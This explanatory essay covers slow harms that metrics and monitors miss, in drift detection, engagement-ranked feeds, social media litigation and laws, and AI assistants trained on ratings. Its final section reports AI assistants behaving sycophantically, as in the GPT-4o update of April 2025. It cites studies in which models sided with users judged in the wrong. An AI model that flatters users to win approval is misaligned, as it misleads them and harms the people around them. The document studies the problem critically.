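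Continuous monitoring also has to track the right variable. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, got worse. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients risks of 10% and 20%, and their true risks fall to 5% and 10%. The model still ranks the groups correctly, but its predictions are twice as high as they should be. A monitor that tracked only the ranking would not detect this error, and doctors who relied on the probabilities might treat patients who didn't need treatment.

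Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), a group led by a team at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared the two alarm rules on medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They simulated a clinic that processes 100 CT images a day for 60 days. The expected images were horizontal slices through the body, but up to 1% had a different orientation in the first month and 3–5% did in the second.

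The researchers averaged a measure of how unusual each day's images were. The three-sigma rule flagged one day about a week after the change, but the average then returned to normal, so a technician could easily have dismissed the alert as a fluke. The CUSUM raised an alarm within two days, and its sum kept moving further from normal, which supported the alarm. In a similar test with chest X-rays, the daily averages after the change stayed on one side of the baseline without crossing the three-sigma threshold, but the CUSUM detected the change after one day.

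The three-sigma rule was good at picking out individual wrong images, with a sensitivity of 98% in the CT task, but averaging 100 images hid the few wrong ones among the many right ones. This was a simulation with archived images, and the change was small but sudden, so it doesn't show how either rule would perform in a working hospital with a slow drift.

An average over all patients can hide harm to a small group. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mammograms in which images from Asian patients made up 4.7% of the suspicious or cancerous cases. If the model's sensitivity for those patients dropped by 20 percentage points, its overall sensitivity would fall by only about 0.9 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.4 points between the researchers' repeated tests. They therefore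 apply a CUSUM to the performance of particular subgroups, and report that it quickly identified simulated declines.

These monitors all track the model or its inputs, so they would miss changes in the people who use it, such as clinicians losing skill as they come to rely on its answers.

### Checking one message at a time

Content filters and many safety tests for chatbots evaluate a single reply. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that such checks are unsuited to emotional harms that develop over weeks or months, because each reply may be acceptable even though the replies cause harm as they accumulate. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how many harms the checks miss.

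A filter that sees only the current reply cannot tell whether that reply is part of a harmful pattern. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it will always be there for them. This may comfort someone who is having a bad evening. But if the chatbot says it every night for three months to someone who has stopped returning friends' calls, it may be helping to isolate them. The filter has to give the same words the same score, so no threshold can allow the first case and block the second.

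Adding up scores for each user would catch some of these cases. A filter might rate each reply from 0 to 1 for encouraging dependence and block anything above 0.8. If a user received 30 replies a day, each rated 0.1, the filter would pass all 1,800 replies over two months. If replies to a typical user averaged 0.05, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart with that baseline, an allowance of 0.02 and a limit of 5 would gain 0.03 for each reply to this user and trigger an alarm within a week.

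But the sum is useful only if the individual ratings detect some of the harm. If the filter rates the comforting message zero because its words are harmless, 90 such ratings still add up to zero. A better monitor would also have to consider the user's situation, such as whether they are sleeping or seeing friends, which a provider can learn only by collecting more information about their life. Ifländer and colleagues note that inferring people's emotions can itself violate their privacy and may lead them to police what they feel. Linking a person's conversations over several months adds to the privacy problem.

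Asking users how they are doing avoids some of that intrusion, but it introduces another moving baseline. Ifländer and colleagues describe a system gradually reshaping what a person feels and pays attention to, so that the new responses seem natural and the person can't easily tell what they have stopped caring about. Someone who answers a monthly survey by comparing this month with the last may never report a change. The provider could instead compare each answer with one the user gave before they started using the chatbot, if it had collected one. Surveying only users would still miss the effects on friends and relatives, who may bear some of the harm when a chatbot takes their place.

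### The cost of false alarms

Lowering a monitor's alarm limit makes it more sensitive but also causes more false alarms. One false alarm every 370 days is tolerable for a single well. A company that applies the three-sigma rule every day to 1,000 combinations of variables and user groups should expect 2.7 false alarms a day, or nearly 1,000 a year. An alarm for a real, slow-developing harm will be easy to overlook among them. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that frequent alerts lead engineers to ignore them or switch the monitoring off.

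Requiring more evidence before each alarm delays the detection of small shifts much more than large ones. According to a formula that Bourazas gives, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 3.5 produces a false alarm about every 200 readings. Raising the limit to 5.1 reduces this to about one every 1,000 readings. The average delay in detecting a shift of 1σ rises only from about 7 readings to 10, but for a shift of 0.25σ it rises from 56 to 148. Bourazas's rule of setting the allowance to half the expected shift would shorten the delay for the smaller shift, but someone must decide in advance that such a small shift is worth catching.

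Slow harms are easier to monitor in one respect, because there is often time to collect more data before acting. Suppose the well's software averages its readings over each 30-day month and compares that average with the fixed baseline from before pumping. If the daily variations are independent, averaging reduces their standard deviation by a factor of about 5.5. A three-sigma rule for the monthly averages then has about a 91% chance of detecting the fall within three months, compared with roughly 50% for the same rule applied to daily readings. False alarms would occur about once every 30 years instead of once a year.

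Averaging helps less if a dry spell keeps readings low for weeks, because 30 related readings contain less information than 30 independent ones. A monthly average could also come too late for a harm like the hopper's fall, where the damage happens suddenly after a short period of drift. The designers would then have to accept more false alarms or leave a wider safety margin.

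## Recommender systems that maximise engagement

A monitor can also miss a slow harm because the harm makes its readings look better. Companies usually measure a feed's success by *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time and session length. If a feed becomes harder to put down, engagement goes up, and the company will probably count the change as an improvement.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows with a mathematical model that this can happen even at a company whose only aim is to make its users happy.

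### A user in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and looks at one item after another. Four quantities describe what happens:

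- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side, while it is still interested.
- W is what the reflective side would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
- p is the chance that an item makes the impulsive side go straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, it gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average. After that the content is worth nothing to it and each further item costs it W, but the user can't leave until an item fails to grip the impulsive side. This overrun lasts p/(1−p) items on average. Adding the two phases gives

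expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, the user stays away, and both utility and session length are zero.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Average session length | Expected utility |
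|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 items | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 items | 0 |
| Above 0.909 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A company that raised p in small steps would see sessions double in length, and then the user would disappear. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only p varies, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. They call the sudden departure going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users. The user's loss grows gradually, but session length, which the company can see, increases at every step until it drops to zero.

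### What a longer session can mean

If the average session on a feed grows from 10 items to 19, p may have risen from 0 to 0.9, in which case the user's utility has fallen from 10 to 1. But p could also still be 0, and q could have risen from 0.9 to 0.947 because the content holds the reflective side's interest for longer. In that case, utility has risen from 10 to 19. The average session length is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell them apart.

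An A/B test can establish, through random assignment, that a new ranking rule caused the longer sessions, but not whether users welcomed the extra items. A company that knew the model was exactly right could look at how much session length varies, since the standard deviation would be about 13 items in the harmful case and 18 in the good one. But real users differ in both p and q, which would make that difference harder to see.

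Session length can also fail to reflect a real improvement. Its formula does not contain v, so if every item became more valuable and v rose from 2 to 3, utility at p = 0 would double from 10 to 20 while sessions stayed at 10 items.

Engagement can still be a useful measure, because gripping content is often better content too. Kleinberg and colleagues include a case where v rises along with p. If v = 2 + p in the example above, utility rises from 10 to a peak of 14.7 as p goes from 0 to 0.68, and sessions lengthen from 10 items to about 12. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at p = 0.95, when sessions are almost 30 items long. A company that surveyed its users early on would correctly find that satisfaction rose with engagement, but it would be wrong to keep relying on that result once p passed 0.68.

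The model assumes a well-meaning platform, so replacing the owners would not remove the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an independent browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed by the user's own activity would have the same problem. Real platforms also earn money from the time users spend on them, and the model doesn't measure how much of the damage comes from this incentive and how much from misreading users.

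The model has limits that matter for slow harms. Its baseline is the reflective side's preferences, which it treats as the user's real ones. It also assumes that people can judge accurately whether a visit is worthwhile. Someone who thought p was 0.9 when it was really 0.95 would expect to gain 1 from each visit but actually lose 9, with sessions of 29 items, and would have no reason to quit until they noticed. Finally, the model assumes that one visit has no effect on the next, so the user forms no habit and their tastes stay the same. A recommender that plans far enough ahead may have an incentive to change those tastes. The model can therefore explain why someone might regret an evening on a feed, but not how years of use might make them ill.

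### A campaign to send people to bed

Hohnhold and colleagues at Google could detect the slow harm from extra adverts because annoyed users clicked less. Companies that run feeds may not get that warning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms built around a spring 2022 campaign to reduce late-night use of its app. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep.

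From 29 April to 6 May, the platform gave these clips a ranking bonus for a random 10% of its users, only between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user had received one clip. The ranking was otherwise unchanged. It scored each video by predicted behaviour, such as how long the user would watch and whether they would like or share it, with weights that reflected the company's business goals.

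Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the bonus with 100,000 who weren't. During the campaign, the eligible users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later their night-time use was still 3.6% higher. Their overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks and then returned to normal.

Only 18% of the eligible users received a clip, against 2% of the others. If the clips caused the whole difference in night-time use between the two groups, each person who saw one because of the bonus increased their night-time use by an amount equal to 93% of the comparison group's average. These people opened the app in the middle of the night, so they presumably already used it more than average at that hour, and their own use would have risen by less than 93%.

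Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from the clips. In their explanation, it had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, and because those users rarely saw any, it had little data with which to correct this until the campaign supplied it. In the eight weeks afterwards, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the eligible users' recommendations than of the comparison group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that fans of celebrity content already watched. If the clips had only been a novelty, their effect should have faded when they stopped, and dozens of other categories should not have changed.

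The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. In almost every category, the eligible users also became more likely to play what the system recommended. Better matching could have caused this, but the clips could also have changed the users themselves by acting as adverts for entertainment.

It is harder to say whether anyone was worse off. Luo and colleagues describe the lasting effect as a better match between the feed and people's tastes, and their main results concern app use, not sleep or satisfaction. Extra viewing at 3 a.m. could mean that the feed was better or that it was harder to stop watching. But the campaign failed at its stated aim. The platform pursued that aim through the content of 28 videos and left the ranking objective unchanged, so the recommender used people's responses to a bedtime reminder to learn what would keep them watching. The campaign would have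 looked like a success in a routine one-week test judged on engagement.

### What people say about ranked feeds

Asking users is a more direct way to find out whether engagement reflects what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In early 2023 they asked about 800 users to rate the tweets that the engagement-based ranking had picked for them and the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Among political tweets, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and 46% expressed hostility towards political opponents, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the ranked selection overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets.

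The ranking served these users fairly well in general but badly on one kind of content, a difference that an average satisfaction score would have hidden. The audit recorded only immediate reactions to tweets, so it can't show how months of angrier political content affected anyone. The users may also have been wrong about what was good for them.

Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who switched from a ranked feed to a chronological one, or deactivated Facebook, reduced their use or engagement by roughly 20–50%. A drop of that size shows that ranking strongly affects behaviour but, like a longer session, it doesn't show whether people wanted to spend that time.

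Personalised ranking can help people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings benefited consumers substantially compared with showing everyone the bestsellers, although some gained much more than others. For *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, Sataua (2026) interviewed Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils. Magid switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and went back. He would prefer less aggressive recommendations that relied more on the friends and interests a user had chosen. This would keep personalisation but change its objective, whereas courts and legislatures have mostly adopted other remedies.

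### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman, Kaley (KGM in court documents). She had sued in 2023, saying that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and were not unanimous.

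Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on the design of the apps, including features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which gives a feed no natural end. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these features plausibly raise p, because they remove moments at which the impulsive side might give up control.

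The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), and YouTube followed within days. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, but no other jury in Los Angeles has reached a verdict. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, leaving Snap as the only remaining defendant. Snap settled in early November during jury selection. The next test trials should begin in March 2027.

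Lawsuits are one way a harm can affect a company's objective. But the signal arrives many years after the recommendations, as a single sum of money. An engineer can't tell from the $6 million or a confidential settlement which ranking decisions did the damage, so the company still has a credit assignment problem.

### Do feeds cause mental illness?

The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. Scientists who ask whether feeds cause depression want to know how much more depression there is, across many people, than there would have been without feeds. Even if the jury was right about Kaley, the verdict doesn't show how common such harm is, because her case was one of thousands and was not chosen at random.

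The case also does not separate the effects of the feed from those of other features. Kaley testified to an emotional "rush" from likes and notifications, which are separate from the ranking of posts. Her lawyers could win by showing that the product as a whole was negligently designed, but a designer who wants to fix it needs to know which part to change.

Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and cannot be linked to a single app. Teenage mental health is complex, but a harm with many causes can still have one important cause in a particular case. For example, smoking can be an important cause of one patient's lung cancer even though asbestos also causes the disease.

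Much of the evidence about whole populations is correlational. For example, Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, said that adolescents who use social media for more than three hours a day are twice as likely to have symptoms of anxiety and depression, and that average daily use among adolescents was 4.8 hours (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

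Heavy users of social media could be twice as likely as light users to have symptoms even if social media had no effect. In a group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 might have symptoms for reasons unrelated to social media. If 70% of those 200 use social media heavily, perhaps because they are lonely or can't sleep, and 50% of the other 800 do, then 26% of the heavy users will have symptoms, compared with 13% of the light users. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same teenagers over time and accounting for their earlier health, but they can only adjust for differences they have measured.

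Researchers disagree sharply about how much smartphones and social media harm teenagers' mental health. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that their spread in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in a review for *Nature* that year that research has found mostly small or mixed associations. When studies do find a link over time, she wrote, it is often that young people who already have problems use the platforms more or differently.

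Experiments can establish the direction of causation, but they have not yet done so for the question in dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies that induced people to stop using social media. Participants seemed no less happy afterwards, and some seemed happier. This is evidence against the idea that heavy use shows how much people benefit. But people who stop lose messages from friends as well as the feed, so these studies can't separate the effects of the two. They also provide little evidence about how ten years of use affects a child, because participants stopped for only a few weeks.

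A longer experiment on individuals could still find that quitting an app has no benefit, or is even harmful, although everyone would be better off if nobody used it. A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends who are still online, while a whole school that quit together might go back to meeting in person.

A trial of the ranking itself would have to keep teenagers on the same platform, randomly assign them to different ranking objectives, and measure their sleep and symptoms a year or more later. If 10% of teenagers would develop a disorder in that time anyway, detecting a rise to 11% would take about 15,000 people in each group by the usual rule for sizing experiments. Most academic researchers would struggle to recruit that many, though it is a small number for a platform. A rise of one percentage point would still mean 10,000 extra cases for every million teenagers, so a harm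 too small for most existing studies to detect could be large enough to justify changing the product.

The evidence is too uncertain to support either side's strongest claims. The California Attorney General's public explanation of the state's feed law says that heavy social media use "is associated with" harm to young people's mental health. In October 2026, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), the same office told an appeals court that personalised feeds "cause an array of harms to children". The first claim has much stronger evidence than the second. Equally, a company is poorly placed to treat the lack of a decisive experiment as reassurance if it could run one and hasn't.

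### A limit on hours

New Mexico's case against Meta produced a detailed order about what the company must change. In March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury there imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for violating consumer protection law. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's separate claim that Meta's platforms are a public nuisance, a category that traditionally covers conduct such as polluting a river. He ruled for the state in August and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat the harm.

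*Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes the judge comparing Meta's platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its fence. He listed families, schools, hospitals and law enforcement among those who bear the burden. Engagement data contain nothing about these groups. Meta argued that it had not interfered with a public right, such as access to clean air or water, and that the case ignored the influence of other platforms.

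The order would last five years. It restricts notifications and what Meta's chatbots may discuss with children, and limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, the level at which Murthy said the risk doubles. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) notes that the ruling set no deadline and that nobody yet knows how well the measures would protect teenagers. Meta has said it will appeal.

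KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that Biedscheid repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not order changes to the ranking algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. The feed may therefore continue to maximise engagement within the 90 hours.

A settlement in August between Meta and nearly every US state and territory goes a little further. Meta valued it at about $18 billion, part of which depends on whether its competitors reach similar deals. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* describes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, night-time restrictions, and limits on notifications during school. Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed without algorithmic ranking, and parents can make it the default.

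Time limits are a blunt remedy because, like session-length metrics, they don't distinguish welcome use from unwelcome use. In the example with p = 0.9, an average session contains ten items that the reflective side wanted and nine that it didn't, and a monthly cap doesn't single out the nine. A cap could cut off a teenager who is using videos to learn the guitar on the 28th of the month, yet never affect one who spends two miserable hours on the app every night. The great advantage of a limit over a better objective is that a court can check whether the company has complied.

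### California's definition of an addictive feed

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed", meaning one ranked using the user's past behaviour, without a parent's consent. The law also sets a default limit of one hour a day on such feeds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Minors may still search, follow accounts and read posts in chronological order.

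Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what goes into a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Edward Davila disagreed in August 2026 and refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that a platform expresses a value judgement when it removes posts about self-harm. But in his view a personalised feed expresses nothing, because it is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests, and an algorithm shows someone cat videos because it predicts they will watch them, not to express the company's opinion of cats.

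This description of an engagement-maximising system is accurate about the company but overstates how well the feed mirrors users' interests. The feed reflects what people did, which Kleinberg and colleagues argue can differ from what interests them. Oddly, the reasoning may also give a platform a stronger claim to constitutional protection if it stops ranking by predicted viewing and ranks by its own idea of what is good for teenagers, because Davila regards that sort of value judgement as speech.

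A second law, AB 1709, is stricter. From 1 January 2027 it will ban addictive feeds and autoplay for users under 16, even with parental consent, though these users may keep their accounts. According to IBTimes UK, it defines an addictive feed as one that uses information about the user or their device to recommend, select or prioritise other users' posts. This definition depends on the data used to rank posts, not on what the ranking is designed to achieve. The law therefore seems to ban a feed that uses a teenager's stated goals to help them stop scrolling, but allow one that shows every teenager in the state the most-clicked videos of the day.

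Legislators have a reason to write the rule this way, because a law that names the harm itself may be too unclear to enforce. Another California law prohibited uses of children's data that were materially detrimental to them. Fox Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, explains that a federal appeals court found this too vague in March 2026, partly because companies could not tell whether it covered things like lost sleep. However, a law that names a feature will have its own specification gap.

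Several objections are based on that gap. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that SB 976 also restricts what teenagers can read and say. In its lawsuit against AB 1709, TikTok describes a mother who has set a 30-minute daily limit and is happy for her 15-year-old to get personalised videos about music and science. The company complains that she could no longer make that choice (quoted in *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). TikTok's lawyers invented the example, but the drawback is real because the ban applies equally to families for whom the feed works well.

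The appeals court will probably hear the challenge to SB 976 in spring 2027. Google, Meta and TikTok sued over AB 1709 in November. Atkins (2026) reports in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* that the state declined on 3 December to postpone that law.

If AB 1709 takes effect, it could provide some of the missing evidence on mental health. Children in California would keep their accounts and friends but lose personalised feeds and autoplay, while children in most other states would still have both. Researchers could compare how sleep and symptoms changed in each group. This would come closer to isolating the effect of the feed than studies in which people give up social media entirely. The comparison would be imperfect, since some children will lie about their age and other states are passing their own laws. Researchers would also need a baseline measurement of the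 children's health from before 1 January.

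## Assistants and decision aids judged one answer at a time

Companies that train AI assistants can show someone two answers to the same question and ask which is better. This is a better signal than engagement measures such as clicks, because choosing between answers takes some thought and watching another video may not. But the person is judging answers to one question, usually within minutes of reading them, and many of the disputed harms come from using an assistant for months.

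### What a rating can register

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A language model writes two answers, A and B, to a prompt x, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, the company trains a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score r. In the most common version, the scores predict the raters' choices through the formula

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

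The company then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant about a quarrel with her sister. Answer A assures her that she was right to walk out, and answer B asks how the evening might have looked to the sister. If 70% of raters prefer A, the formula puts its score about 0.85 above B's. The difference is the same whether the sisters make up within a week or never speak again, because the reward model receives no information about what happened next. The sister's feelings don't affect it either, since she isn't one of the raters. Rating single answers therefore sets the objective's time horizon and scope, even if nobody at the company discussed either. Raising the discount factor γ wouldn't help, because there are no later rewards to weight.

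Anderson and colleagues say that ratings also determine the assistant's role. Smooth, compliant answers get high ratings, so the assistant does what the user asks unless a safety rule forbids it, even when the user would have been better off with a coach who argued back.

Raters could make up for the short horizon, though, by looking ahead. A company could hire family counsellors and tell them to mark down answers that make a reconciliation less likely. Their ratings would then be a surrogate for the outcome, and its accuracy would depend on how well the counsellors could predict that outcome from a page of text. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button has no such instructions and, in this case, is also involved in the quarrel.

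In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term *alignment myopia* for the general problem of focusing narrowly on immediate preferences and neglecting later effects. They argue that current training treats people's immediate preferences as a good guide to their own long-term interests and to society's. They review effects on thinking, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and agency, and in each area they identify a benefit that ratings capture and a harm that ratings miss. For example, an assistant that finishes a student's essay gets a good rating for the essay, and the rating doesn't fall if the student can't write the next one. Some harms appear only across many people, as when everyone brainstorms with the same assistant and their ideas converge. Training a model on written principles reduces the reliance on ratings, but Denton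 and colleagues note that such methods still generally focus on isolated outputs.

They also concede that short-sighted training is not the only cause of the harms they describe, so fixing it would not prevent all of them. For example, a student who receives a correct, honest and unflattering solution to every exercise may still learn nothing, and better ratings of individual solutions would not change that. To blame alignment myopia for a particular harm, one has to show that training on ratings produced a behaviour and that the behaviour caused the harm; the best-documented case is flattery.

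### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers call an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users *sycophancy*. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. By Friday all users had the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

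OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, explains that training combines several reward signals, which cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

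Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but their effects can add up. For example, suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 1 point, and each of three changes raises it by 0.4. Any one change leaves a net penalty of 0.6 points, and any two leave a penalty of 0.2. All three together produce a net gain of 0.2 points, and training begins to favour flattery.

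Before release, the new model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Safety tests mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

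The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval, even if its answers haven't improved.

OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal and left the other changes in place, so the public can't tell how much that signal contributed. The problem was also unusually easy to catch, because the model was so sycophantic that the company noticed within three days. A version that was only slightly too agreeable could have passed the same tests and stayed in use for years.

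The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would take later effects on users into account, but it would still leave out other people, such as the woman's sister.

### What flattery does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often than people did. For one set of questions, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

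Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat. Half talked to a sycophantic assistant that endorsed their actions and half to one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, the people with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the assistant more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In another experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on them.

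These effects are fairly large for one conversation, but the researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, and nobody checked whether the participants apologised. The researchers also compared the flattering assistant with one that disapproved, so part of the 1.04 points may be the effect of criticism rather than harm from flattery. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral assistant but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

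Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral assistant and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers passed each of the neutral version's replies through a second model to remove leftover validating language.

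After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than people who used the neutral one, and found the assistant more helpful. But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), though they did not spend less time with others. The researchers attribute this to the assistant raising the standard for friends and family. Participants felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points with the neutral version but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one.

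This comes close to directly demonstrating alignment myopia. A company that asked for a rating after every session would have chosen the sycophantic version, but it would have had a reason to hesitate if it had asked about users' social lives over the three weeks.

The effect is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this outcome in advance as exploratory. They also chose conversation topics where validation could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so ordinary use might have less effect. They found no difference in general emotional well-being between users of the sycophantic version and users of the others.

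Letting users choose an assistant's style, which OpenAI also planned in 2025, may not help much. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

Experiments with paid participants might not resemble what people do at home. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could undermine the user's judgement or control. The worst examples included emphatic agreement that someone was persecuting the user, firm moral verdicts on people who weren't there, and complete scripts for personal messages that users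 appeared to send word for word. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 was severe, though the rate was much higher on topics such as relationships. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100,000 severe cases daily.

Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, as the myopia argument would predict. Such conversations also became more common over time, but that could be because people began bringing more personal problems to the assistant. The study measures how often the potential for harm arises, but it can't measure how often anyone is harmed because the transcripts don't show what happens after a conversation ends.

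### Advice, company and loneliness

People act on what assistants tell them. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, randomly assigning them to discuss either a problem with their health, career or relationships, or their hobbies (the control group). Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

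Following the assistant's advice did participants no measurable good compared with a control group that discussed hobbies. People who talked about a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, but the two groups were level by the follow-up. Symptoms of anxiety or depression worsened for about 6–8% of people in both groups. Everyone in the study talked to an assistant, so the study can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, and one 20-minute chat is a poor guide to the effects of nightly use by someone in distress.

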